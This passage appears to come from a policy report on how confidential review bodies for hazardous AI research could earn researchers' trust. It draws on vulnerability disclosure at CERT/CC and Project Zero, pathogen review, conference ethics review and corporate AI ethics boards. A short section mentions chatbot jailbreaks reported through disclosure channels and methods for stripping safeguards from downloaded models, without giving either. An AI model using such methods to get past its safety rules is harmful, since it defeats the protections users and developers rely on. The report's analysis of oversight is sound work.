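| People exposed to the harm | Warnings, and the power to stop a dangerous test | Researchers of every kind who are in a hurry |
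| Countries outside the US and China | A vote, and access to the technology | Leading companies and their governments, which want to keep some details secret |

The body therefore cannot treat researchers as a single bloc. Strict limits on releasing models would seriously harm open-weight developers but barely affect companies that keep their models private. If such companies filled the researchers' seats, they could vote for caution and weaken their competitors at the same time. Expensive safeguards would divide researchers in a similar way. The Asilomar rules allowed some biologists to continue their work only in high-containment laboratories, which were scarce. Requiring AI researchers to run hazardous tests on specially secured computers would inconvenience a large company but could end a university group's work.

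People exposed to the harm are the hardest to seat, because they often don't know they are exposed until something goes wrong. Nobody could have named in advance the owners of the 15 systems that installed the malicious Python package in 2026. Volunteers who run public software repositories could speak for some exposed people, and security staff at hospitals or power grids could speak for others. Exposed people would also disagree with each other. A hospital might want researchers to find and fix flaws in its software quickly, even if the tests carried some risk for everyone else.

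Countries outside the US and China have even less in common. Some have AI companies, and many depend on downloadable models, so their governments could side with open-weight developers on releases and with exposed people on safety. One remedy, modeled on the FSC's division between North and South, is to reserve half of each group's votes for members from outside the US and China. This would give those members real influence over the rules, but a company in California or Beijing could still ignore the body if it had no power over the company's government or customers.

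An assembly of all these groups would be too slow and too public to rule on individual experiments, but it could write the criteria that a small panel of specialists and long-serving lay members would apply. Someone would need to check the panel's rulings, because the FSC's members lost faith more in how auditors applied the standards than in the standards themselves.

Requiring a majority in every group would favor whoever benefits from the status quo. If hazardous AI research is allowed until the assembly restricts it, companies could block restrictions indefinitely. If the research has to wait for approval, the most cautious group could delay it indefinitely, and researchers would have good reason to avoid the body. To prevent this, each criterion could expire after about a year unless every group votes to renew it. A temporary rule, agreed in advance, would then apply until the groups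 agree on a new criterion.

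## How can a body that works in confidence build a track record?

Researchers outside a review body have to judge it by its record, and much of that record is secret when the work is hazardous. For example, if a panel persuades a lab to cut a step from a paper because that step would have helped an amateur build a weapon, the panel would have to publish the step to prove it was right.

Prevented harms are also hard to count. If the panel cuts part of a paper and nobody misuses what is published, the cut may have worked, or nobody may have wanted to misuse the paper. Some failures are easier to see. An approval that ends in disaster makes the news, and a researcher whose project the panel refused will complain to colleagues, though perhaps without being free to describe it. A competent body can therefore look useless or obstructive.

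Computer security has dealt with a version of this problem since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) began handling reports of software flaws.

### How a flaw gets from finder to public

On November 2, 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a self-copying program, or worm, that he meant as a harmless experiment. It spread to thousands of computers and brought the early internet to a halt. The Pentagon's research agency, which sponsored the internet, soon set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Slayton and Clarke (2020) point out in *Trusting Infrastructure* that the computer scientists who stopped the worm had relied on knowing one another. Most of the new center's staff were outside that circle, and some had never worked in security, so people had to trust the center itself.

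CERT/CC does not decide whether anyone may look for flaws. It decides what it will publish about a flaw and when, which makes it a review body for publication only. Finders are free to go elsewhere, so their willingness to use it says something about trust. A report now goes through these steps, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*:

1. The finder reports the flaw. CERT/CC tries to verify it and decides whether to take the case.
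2. CERT/CC contacts the vendor, meaning the company or project that makes the software.
3. The vendor works on a patch to repair the flaw. CERT/CC plans to publish 45 days after it first tried to reach the vendor.
4. A week or two before publication, CERT/CC sends a draft to the vendor and the finder for comment.
5. On the agreed date, CERT/CC and usually the vendor or finder publish the flaw and explain how to fix it or limit the danger.

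In what security researchers call coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who found the flaw can comment throughout, but the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has the final say over what appears on its website.

### Why researchers went around the center

In its early years, CERT/CC gave vendors no deadline for fixing flaws. The security expert Schneier (2001) writes in *Crypto-Gram* that it waited for a patch before publishing, so vendors had no reason to hurry. Many flaws stayed open for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public.

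The advisories that did come out were often vague. In November 1993 Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could post a flaw without waiting for an intermediary to edit it. Goerzen and Coleman, in *From subversives to CEOs*, describe its first archived post, which was about a recent CERT advisory. A mathematician at the University of Florida replied that the post had exactly the information he wanted, "without a bunch of legal noise". People with NASA addresses were soon trading details with hackers on the list.

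Publishing everything about a flaw became known as full disclosure. CERT/CC had defenders even on Bugtraq, where Vixie (1994) called the "anti-CERT sentiment" misplaced and argued that CERT/CC did a good service by warning vendors before everybody knew about a flaw. But in the typical case Vixie described, attackers were already using the flaw when CERT/CC heard of it, and some vendors ignored the warning, so the account supports the critics about as much as it supports CERT/CC.

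Full disclosure also helped attackers. Scott Culp of Microsoft listed five malicious programs, including Code Red and Nimda, that exploited flaws researchers had already demonstrated. Schneier still thought full disclosure had done much more good than harm, because it had shamed vendors into fixing flaws. But he opposed distributing ready-made attack tools and wanted vendors to get a few weeks' notice before publication.

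Part of CERT/CC's trouble was that a finder who sent in a report could hear nothing for years and not know whether the staff were pressing the vendor every week or had forgotten the report.

### What deadlines changed

In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, "regardless of the existence or availability of patches". It explained that without responsible disclosure, finders often felt they had no choice but to go public to coerce the vendor. CERT/CC would still not distribute attack code, and it promised to publish information from vendors who disagreed with its assessment.

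With the deadline, vendors could no longer keep a flaw secret by delaying, and finders knew how long they would have to wait. Outsiders who knew nothing about the flaw could also check whether CERT/CC had kept to the deadline.

CERT/CC allowed exceptions to the promise. It could publish early if attackers were already using a flaw, or late if the repair meant changing a technical standard. A Finnish university group found a serious problem in network management software in October 2001, but the public did not learn of it until February 2002. According to Crypto-Gram, CERT/CC explained that it had many vendors to contact and that some of them did not take the problem seriously. CERT/CC's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day period and the exceptions.

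Next Generation Security Software, an important contributor to CERT/CC, stopped sending it reports after learning that CERT/CC had told paying sponsors about six flaws before patches existed (*Security Flaw Finder Severs Ties with CERT*). The 11-person firm had published 49 alerts in 2002. One of its founders objected that CERT/CC was profiting from the firm's work and that nobody knew who was getting the warnings. CERT/CC's manager answered that the practice had been in its public policy for over two years, and that operators of critical systems needed time to defend themselves. Both had a point, but a review body that relies on a published policy to tell researchers who will see their work can expect the same dispute. It would do better to name the recipients when a researcher submits work and to keep a log of who opens the file.

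Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Google's researchers had previously let vendors set the timetable for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months, according to Google Project Zero (2019). The team argues that attackers often find the same flaws independently, so keeping a flaw secret does not keep users safe. If the vendor releases a patch in time, the team publishes the details 30 days later, so that users have a chance to install it. Google (2015) described 90 days as a middle course and cited another program that allowed 120.

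Project Zero reports flaws that its own staff find, so its record is better evidence of how vendors respond to a deadline than of how a review body should treat other people's research. But the record is unusually complete. By July 2025 the team had set 90-day deadlines for 2,131 flaws that counted as valid, and had disclosed 95 of them with no patch available. It therefore reports that vendors fixed 95.5% "under deadline".

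That figure is a little generous because it includes patches released during a 14-day grace period. Since February 2015, when the grace period began, vendors have fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days, or 84.5%. Another 238 patches came during the grace period, and 60 flaws went public unpatched. Anyone can calculate this rate because Project Zero publishes the counts. It also lists the ten times it extended a deadline, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

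### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

Project Zero says one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years. Other things changed in those years, including how seriously software companies took security, so this is weak evidence that the deadline caused the improvement.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, compared publicly known flaws with flaws known only to the vendor. They found that vendors released patches faster when flaws were disclosed and when flaws were more severe. But when the blog The Shape of Code (2016) plotted how long flaws in the same data, from 2001 to 2003, had gone without a patch, the curves seemed to contradict the popular belief that publicity hurries vendors. The plot doesn't adjust for differences between the two groups of flaws, so I give the statistical study more weight, though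 the disagreement is still a reason not to read too much into raw averages.

Competition may also speed up patching. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, found that vendors released patches 1.64 times faster when a flaw affected several of them, perhaps because none wanted to be last.

A patch protects nobody until people install it. *Speedrunning the Maze*, a study of one large organization, found that the organization took a median of 13.2 days to deal with urgent warnings that required patching. It finished within 48 hours, a recommended industry practice, only 16.2% of the time. A body that measured its success by the date of the vendor's patch would miss this delay.

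Deadlines probably speed up patches, though it is unclear by how much. Their value for a track record is better established, because both sides can see a missed deadline.

### Coordinated disclosure in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial that makes even its unfinished cases partly public. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the disclosure deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025), announcing the trial, called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The main aim was to warn companies that build the flawed component into their own products. Big Sleep, a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero, adopted the same rule. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives the policy a mixed assessment.

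Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* log for flaws reported in 2026 listed 57 closed cases on November 3, with a median fix time of 42 days. Three had taken longer than 90 days. Another 44 cases were open and within their deadlines, and six were overdue. Five of those six were in Android or Pixel, Google's own products, and the oldest had been waiting more than seven months. A company that wanted only good publicity would have left them out, so their inclusion gives outsiders some reason to believe the other figures, although they can't check whether the log is complete.

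CERT/CC coordinated 5.8% of the flaws that the US government's national database listed for 2012, but only 0.2% of those listed for 2019, according to Sridhar, Householder and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing*. Its share could have fallen without finders losing trust in it, because the number of listed flaws more than tripled, CERT/CC chose to concentrate on cases where it could help most, and many vendors now have their own security teams. Its volume of email has stayed roughly level since 2008. A review body's caseload is similarly hard to interpret, since it can fall because researchers are avoiding the body or because they no longer need it.

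The same channels now carry reports about AI systems. In April 2025 CERT/CC published a note on two jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. They worked on chatbots from several competing companies, so telling only one company would have left the others exposed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper published that year by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed standard report forms, legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith, and a center to pass reports to every affected developer.

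However, coordinated disclosure depends on a patch. Once users have installed it, the details are mostly harmless and the whole case can be published. A developer can sometimes fix a jailbreak, but nobody can patch a cheap method for removing the safeguards from a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Waiting 90 days to publish that method would only delay the harm.

### The closed review of enhanced pathogens

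Biology has had this harder kind of secret for years. In December 2017 the US health department ended a three-year pause on funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It replaced the pause with a review called P3CO ("potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight"). If a funding agency such as NIH thought proposed research might produce an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, it sent the proposal to a panel in the department, which advised on whether to fund it.

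The department published the criteria but kept the panel's membership, deliberations and assessments of risk and benefit secret. It did not announce the first approvals either. The public learned of them in February 2019, when *Science* reported that the panel had cleared flu research by Kawaoka and Fouchier, whose H5N1 papers had caused the 2012 dispute.

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch objected in the *Washington Post* that month. They argued that an accident could harm people anywhere, yet nobody outside the government could see why officials thought the benefits justified the risk, or judge how rigorous the review had been. They also doubted that the experiments should go ahead at all, so publishing the reviews alone would not have satisfied them.

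The department had told *Science* that it could not release the reviews because they contained proprietary information and details that mattered in the competition for grants. This is a fair reason to black out a scientist's unpublished ideas, but a poor one for hiding that a project was approved or what kinds of expertise the panel had. Officials might have had a better argument for keeping reviewers' names secret, since named reviewers can face lobbying or threats, but they could still have published each reviewer's field and employer.

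A January 2023 GAO report found that the panel had reviewed only three projects since 2017. That is too few for an approval rate to mean much. GAO recommended that the department share more non-sensitive information about the process, including who took part. Outsiders also needed to know how many proposals the funders had considered sending to the panel but had not sent. Three reviews out of four proposals considered would mean the panel saw nearly everything that looked risky, while three out of 200 would mean much depended on judgments that nobody outside could examine.

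Most of what P3CO's critics wanted to see would not have helped anyone make a virus. Technical details may have to stay secret indefinitely, but that doesn't justify the same secrecy about how the panel reached its decision.

### What a confidential body can publish

A review body could publish case counts and turnaround times, starting in its first month. It should include open cases, as Project Zero does, because an average over finished cases leaves out stalled ones. It should also report how many projects were considered for review but deliberately not sent.

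The useful categories for decisions are approved as submitted, approved after changes, refused and withdrawn. Withdrawals matter because a researcher who gives up after four months of questions has in effect been refused.

Reasons are harder to publish. The old CERT advisories left out so much that some readers could not act on them and went elsewhere. A panel could give the researchers concerned a full explanation and write a shorter one for everyone else. For example, it could write, "The panel asked the researchers to withhold their fine-tuning data, because a person without laboratory training could have used it to get working instructions from an open model." This gives away little that attackers don't know, and the next applicant can plan around it, which would be impossible if the panel wrote only that it "had security concerns".

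Publishing dissents shows researchers when a decision was close. After the 2012 vote on Fouchier's flu paper, readers knew that 6 of 18 biosecurity advisers had disagreed and roughly why. If a body decided such uncertain questions unanimously for several years, I would suspect that its members were not speaking freely.

Each restriction could have an expiry date. For a flaw that somebody can fix, the details would become public on that date unless there was a strong reason to wait, as with CERT/CC's deadline. For a method that nobody can fix, expiry should trigger a new review instead of automatic release. AI moves fast enough that a method worth hiding in January may be in three other papers by December, and the restriction would then hurt only the author who obeyed it.

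The body could also report how many appeals were made and how many succeeded. If none succeeded, the original decisions may have been sound or appealing may have been pointless, and readers would need the body's reasons to tell which.

Small numbers make all of this harder. If only two labs work on a topic, everyone in the field can tell from a line reading "one refusal, automated hacking" whose project it was and where to look for something dangerous. The body could combine several years or merge categories until no line points to a single lab. The US life sciences policy of July 2026 leaves reviewers to solve this problem in their annual report. The same problem would arise in the public log described in a 2026 proposal for reviewing AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

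### Why a low refusal rate proves little

Suppose three review bodies each receive 100 projects and refuse two. Suppose also that we know how many of the projects were too dangerous to go ahead as submitted, which the bodies cannot show us.

| Body | Too dangerous as submitted | Made safe by changes | Refused | Dangerous projects approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
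| C | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |

Bodies A, B and C each refused 2% of the projects submitted to them. Body A received good submissions and judged them all correctly. Body B missed nine out of ten dangerous projects. Body C received the same mix of projects as B but fixed most of the dangerous ones.

In general, the refusal rate is *r* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*, where *p* is the share of submissions that are dangerous, *d* is the share of dangerous projects that the body refuses, and *f* is the share of safe projects that it refuses by mistake. For A, *r* is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. For B, it is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. Outsiders see only *r*, which isn't enough to work out *p*, *d* and *f*.

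Publishing the rate of changes would distinguish C from the others, provided the changes were real improvements and not edits to the wording. A and B would still look the same, with 98 approvals without changes and two refusals each, and researchers might well prefer B.

To tell A from B, someone has to re-examine the approved projects. Suppose auditors with permission to see the files reviewed 20 of the 98 approvals, chosen at random, and could recognize a dangerous project. They would find none at A but would expect to find three or four at B, where the chance of finding none would be only about 1%. The auditors could publish the number of dangerous projects they found without describing any project.

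### Audits by cleared outsiders

CERT/CC has already allowed something like a limited audit. Sridhar and colleagues studied the dates, volumes and case labels of 434,000 of its emails, but not the contents, which CERT/CC withheld to preserve its correspondents' trust. The data were enough to test whether CERT/CC followed its stated priorities, such as favoring flaws that affect many vendors. In 2019, each additional affected vendor raised the odds that CERT/CC would take a case by about a quarter. In 2012, additional vendors lowered the odds, possibly because of a few unusual cases.

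At least one author worked at CERT/CC, so the study was not fully independent. Email records also can't show whether the center's advice was good. Auditors of an AI review body would have to read the cases themselves, so they would need security clearance or a confidentiality agreement, and enough expertise to disagree with the panel. If the panel picked its own auditors, researchers would have little reason to believe the result. Letting researchers' organizations nominate some of the auditors would help.

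Auditors could also identify a few successes that would otherwise go unseen. Another group will often eventually discover and publish a method that the panel restricted. If attackers start using it within weeks, the panel was probably right to restrict it. If a year passes and nobody misuses it, the restriction may have been unnecessary, though defenses could have improved in the meantime. Since the method is now public, the auditors can name the case, publish the panel's original reasoning and let researchers judge it.

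## How have researchers responded to review of AI research so far?

Since about 2018, several organizations have reviewed AI research, or products that use it, for ethical problems. Most of them look for harms of every kind, including biased data and lost privacy as well as misuse and accidents. But their experience is more direct evidence of how AI researchers treat reviewers than the surveys of biomedical scientists are.

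### Stanford holds back the grant money

Researchers must go through Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review panel before they receive certain grants. The panel's main partner is the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which funds projects by the university's faculty.

Each applicant adds a one-page statement to the grant proposal. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, an undated guide for applicants, suggests covering three things for each risk: what could go wrong after the research leaves the lab, what principle researchers in the field should follow to prevent it, and how the team will apply that principle in the project. In one of the guide's examples, an employer or an authoritarian government uses a new sensing algorithm for surveillance. To reduce that risk, the team might promise to design the system so that all data stays on the user's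 device.

HAI first judged proposals on academic merit and forwarded only those it wanted to fund, according to the guide. The panel reads each proposal with its statement and writes back with questions, risks the team has missed, or suggestions for safeguards and collaborators. The researchers reply in writing, and the panel adds their replies, including any promises, to the statement. This exchange takes one to two weeks, according to the panel's web page, Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. The panel then makes its recommendation and HAI releases the money.

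The guide describes the panel's role as "a coach, not a reviewer". The panel cannot veto a project, and if the panel and a team cannot agree, HAI's leaders decide.

In 2021–22 the panel had two staff members and seven faculty members, who came from communication, sociology, computer science, management science, philosophy, history and biomedical ethics. The four faculty co-chairs came from similar fields. The range of expertise was wide, but everyone listed worked at Stanford, so the panel lacked the outside member that the 1978 commission wanted on every IRB.

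### What the first year showed

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for at least one exchange with the researchers on 29% of the proposals for seed grants, which are small awards for early-stage ideas. Including larger grants, it asked 16 teams for an exchange, according to The Stanford Daily, the student newspaper.

The people who designed the panel then surveyed researchers who had gone through it. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) report in *Ethics and Society Review* that all respondents were willing to submit future projects and 58% felt the process had influenced the design of their research. The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true values that fit the data, are 87–100% and 37–77%, which match a sample of 26 people, 15 of whom reported an influence. If the survey went to one lead researcher per proposal, about 63% of those leads answered.

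According to The Stanford Daily, 67% of the teams that the panel had asked for an exchange reported an influence. There were only 16 such teams, so they account for at most 10 or 11 of the 15 researchers who reported one, assuming one answer per team. The others probably changed something just because they had to write the statement.

The survey is weak evidence of trust. The respondents depended on HAI for money and might apply again, so they had a reason to be polite about its review process. Saying they would not return would also have meant giving up a source of grants. Few if any could have resented a rejection, because HAI had already chosen their projects for funding. The sample is also so small that the true share of researchers influenced by the review could be well under half, and those who reported an influence may have made only minor changes.

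The Stanford Daily reports that the panel also received requests to review projects outside the formal grant process, though it does not give a number. These requests are more convincing because researchers made them without being asked.

One team came back for more advice after its review was over, according to a letter to the National Science Foundation from people who run the panel (Stanford HAI, 2024). The team wanted to build an algorithm that predicts whether a new chemical is toxic. While filling in their statement, the researchers realized that someone could use it to find poisons. They promised to publicize the algorithm's proper uses and monitor how people used it.

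The panel thought the tool was so attractive to malicious users that it needed stronger safeguards. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and asked the panel for more help. The panel responded by developing a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine. This account comes from the panel's own staff and chairs, who had reason to choose a success, but the researchers in it pointed out the danger themselves, and a review body for hazardous research would need that kind of candor.

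### Does the Stanford panel still run?

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, from more than 250 researchers. Its staff record the risks that come up in each proposal. Bias came up in 80% of HAI's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%, so even a general ethics panel sees a lot of dual-use research.

Stanford HAI still makes the review a condition of its grants. *2026 Seed Grants*, its call for proposals due in August 2026, requires the one-page statement and offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000. No outside evaluation seems to have followed the first-year study, which is a pity, because the panel now has several times as many cases to learn from.

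An evaluation could check whether researchers keep their promises. The 2026 call requires a final report on findings, impact and publications, but the report does not have to cover what happened to the safeguards. The call also lists the panel's recommendation among the criteria for choosing winners. Applicants who think an alarming statement could lose them the grant have an incentive to describe fewer dangers, a problem the Partnership on AI warned conferences about.

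### NeurIPS asks authors about consequences

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the world's largest AI conferences, reviews research once it is finished. In 2020 it began to require every paper to include a section on broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the question did not apply. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes how the conference used these sections.

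Reviewers checked whether the impact section was adequate but could not reject a paper because of it alone. They could separately flag ethical concerns, and the organizers sent the 13 flagged papers that also had strong technical reviews to a group of ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data.

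Researchers disagreed about whether individual authors were the right people to predict AI's ethical problems, though few disputed that the problems were real. Several reviewers complained on social media about the quality of the statements.

Prunkl and colleagues looked to other fields for signs of what might go wrong. In Britain, a research funder had asked nanoscience applicants to list any environmental, health or social risks their work might create. Very few mentioned environmental effects, none mentioned future effects on society, and most wrote about minor risks such as laboratory safety. In interviews, applicants said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who did better had brought specialists from other disciplines into their projects.

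The US National Science Foundation has long judged applications partly on their benefits to society, and some scientists find this requirement confusing or burdensome. Prunkl and colleagues worried that the NeurIPS rule might cause similar resentment, and that in the worst case researchers would turn against responsible research in general. Their worry was reasonable, but they had no survey of NeurIPS authors and were extrapolating from cases like the NSF's, so they could not show how heavy the burden was.

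*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, provides more direct evidence of resistance. Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021 about attempts to control how researchers share their work, including GPT-2's staged release and the new conference rules. People who wanted more control met resistance from other researchers and the field's institutions. AI researchers normally publish the software behind a paper so that others can check it and build on it, and conferences exist to judge scientific merit. Shevlane concludes that new rules about risk have an "insecure footing" in such a field.

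### The NeurIPS rules in 2026

NeurIPS has since dropped the compulsory section. Its handbook for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026) requires authors to complete a checklist on matters such as reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society. They should still consider possible harms, but can discuss them anywhere in the paper.

NeurIPS sets out its firmer rules in a code of ethics. It does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it says researchers should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as a code of conduct for users. NeurIPS can investigate a suspected violation at any time, revoke a paper's publication and inform the authors' employers.

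At NeurIPS, ethics reviewers provide a second round of review, mainly for papers that someone flagged in the first (NeurIPS, 2026). They comment on risks and recommend changes, but only the program committee decides whether to accept a paper. The committee rejects papers on ethical grounds only for gross violations, which are rare. In past cases, it gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit, an approach broadly in line with the research on procedural justice.

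The conference does not publicly label flagged papers. Researchers whose papers are accepted can choose whether to publish their ethics reviews. This protects people from embarrassment over a mistaken flag, but it also means the public does not see the reviews of rejected papers or those that researchers chose not to publish.

### What authors do once the reviewers have gone

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a similar conference, is the best source of evidence on whether ethics review changes research, because it publishes all its submissions and reviews. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) found 2,498 submissions that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns between 2022 and 2026, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team then searched for later versions of these, found 446, and compared each with the original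 to see whether the authors had addressed the concerns.

| Change in the later version | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None that the team could observe | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The 76 papers with real changes included some whose authors had removed identifying details from data, added safety tests or sought consent. But 83% kept the same methods and procedures.

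Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often answered ethical criticisms at length and made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores. Many of those concessions were missing from the next version, which went to new reviewers who might never learn of the earlier criticism.

Dropping a change made in response to review is poor evidence of trust, because a researcher who had accepted the criticism would presumably have kept the change, although no rule required it. One of the three authors who agreed to an interview compared peer review to a "coin flip". Another called it "an editorial process" and said the central criticism was about presentation, yet recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling. The extra work therefore cannot be the only reason authors leave a flagged problem alone.

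The 83% figure may still make authors look worse than they are. Some flags are mistaken, and authors are then right to leave the research unchanged. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, which cover reviews for language technology conferences, warn that too many flags burden reviewers and could hold back valuable research. In most of the 25 histories, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. The study also misses authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, and it could trace only about a quarter of the flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn.

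The figure could also be too high. Nishi and colleagues did not compare flagged papers with unflagged ones, so some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for reasons unrelated to ethics.

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially tell the next conference about earlier ethics flags and say whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. A new ethics reviewer would assess the issue without seeing the old review. This would make it harder to avoid an objection by resubmitting, but only among conferences that adopted the rule. Authors could still submit elsewhere or post the paper online.

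Researchers can also find that ethics review gives them too little feedback. In interviews by Hantke and colleagues, some security researchers, especially junior ones, said they got no feedback on what they had written about ethics.

### Google's council and who picked it

Two technology companies set up outside bodies to advise them on AI, and both bodies collapsed publicly. They advised more on products and company policy than on individual studies, but a lab that created its own review body would face the same choices about whom to appoint and what powers to give them.

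On March 26, 2019, Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. It was to meet four times that year to discuss questions such as face recognition. Its members included academics, a former US diplomat, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James, mainly because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before its first meeting.

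Google had evidently wanted political variety, and there is a case for it, since a council that only liberals trusted would have had trouble speaking for the public. But Google chose all the members itself, with no formal role for the people who worked on its AI. Employees who objected to a member could not propose someone else or appeal, so they campaigned against the appointment in public. By then, Google had to either overrule its staff or remove James and suggest that a petition could unseat any member.

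An agreed way of nominating members to Google's AI ethics council would not have ended the disagreement about Kay Coles James, but people would have argued about her before the council was announced. The Forest Stewardship Council has separate chambers, which let hostile groups choose their own delegates without approving each other's. Google's council never gave any advice, so nobody can say whether Google would have followed it.

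### Axon's board and what it could stop

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 that was more successful at first. Its members included law professors, civil liberties advocates and technical experts. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed.

In May 2022 Axon's AI ethics board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, although board members had urged the company not to make the announcement. Within days Axon paused the project, and nine of the board's 12 members resigned.

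The members had expertise and had shown they were willing to tell the company no, but they had no formal power to make it wait. The company had followed their advice on face recognition by choice, and it could choose differently once its chief executive felt strongly enough about a product.

The members could still embarrass Axon by resigning, and that prospect may have contributed to the pause, though the plan had also drawn wide public criticism. But members can resign only once, and other experts will remember what happened when a company invites them to join its next board. If Axon had been required to publish the board's advice and wait 30 days before overruling it, the company would have kept the final decision, and members would have had a way to apply pressure without quitting.

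### Secrecy by choice

Some AI researchers have set stricter rules for themselves than any reviewer asked for. Conjecture, a London AI alignment company founded in 2022, published its internal rules on information hazards that year. The rules cover only information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Research on controlling AI can reveal ways to make it more capable, and Conjecture thought that companies would use any such discovery recklessly.

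Every project has one of three levels:

- Secret: only the people on a written list may know about it.
- Private: members of named groups may know, such as everyone at Conjecture and one other organization.
- Public: anyone may know.

Conjecture justifies the short lists with a calculation. If each of 30 employees independently has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the probability that nobody leaks is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. With five people, it would be about 77%.

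Conjecture's policy makes it easy to start a secret project and hard to publish one. Anyone can ask for secrecy, and the coordinator, chief executive Connor Leahy, has to justify a refusal. To move a project from private to public, all its members must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the policy, and was considering prominent alignment researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano.

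Under Conjecture's policy, anyone who leaks a secret on purpose loses their job, including senior leaders. Leahy decides whether a leak was deliberate, though everyone who knows the secret can see his reasoning, and a deputy takes over if he is the suspect. This gives a lot of power to one person with a stake in the company. But the rules on honest mistakes are sensible. Conjecture wanted employees to report slips quickly and planned to be especially lenient in the first few months, whereas the 2026 US life sciences policy includes penalties for failing to recognize a danger.

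Employees' acceptance of these rules is weak evidence about AI researchers in general, because Conjecture preferred not to hire people who had difficulty keeping secrets. Conjecture also admitted that secrecy could be lonely, since most of its staff were young immigrants who socialized mainly with colleagues. Two employees volunteered as confidants.

### Would a wider community accept shared rules?

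Conjecture posted the policy on a forum where alignment researchers discuss their work, partly in the hope that other organizations would adopt something similar. It argued that when two groups each know what the other may repeat and to whom, they can talk more freely and don't have to negotiate new terms for every conversation.

The post also includes most of the arguments against shared rules. Conjecture argued that sharing ideas makes researchers better at their work, and that secrecy can lead two teams to do the same project without knowing it. It also conceded that people usually can't tell in advance which leaks would do serious damage. People who commented on a draft disagreed about some of its content. On the forum, one reader doubted that everyone could keep secrets equally well and suggested that lasting economic security would make some people more reliable.

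Enforcement between organizations depended almost entirely on reputation. Anyone who leaked would lose the trust of everyone else in alignment, which Conjecture thought was enough because the field was small. Losing that trust would matter much less to a machine learning professor who has never needed the alignment community's approval.

Researchers outside alignment would probably object to Conjecture's rules themselves, as well as to the enforcement. The rules are based on the view that faster progress in AI is itself a danger, so they treat more efficient ways to train a network as secrets, while most of the field considers them ordinary, publishable achievements. Researchers would be far more likely to accept a shared rule against publishing instructions for a weapon, since they could do so without agreeing about AGI.

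### Comparing the responses

| Case | Stage of review | Power | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford | Before funding | Can hold up a grant; the funder settles disputes | All surveyed researchers would return, and some sought extra advice |
| NeurIPS | Publication | Ethics reviewers advise; the program committee can reject | Mixed reactions, and complaints about poor statements |
| ICLR | Publication | Reviewers' scores affect acceptance | Authors often made concessions, then dropped them after rejection |
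| Google | Company policy | Advice only | Employees protested and one member withdrew |
| Axon | Product development | Advice only | Nine of 12 members resigned |
| Conjecture | From the start of a project to publication | Can keep work secret and dismiss leakers | Staff accept the rules as a condition of the job |

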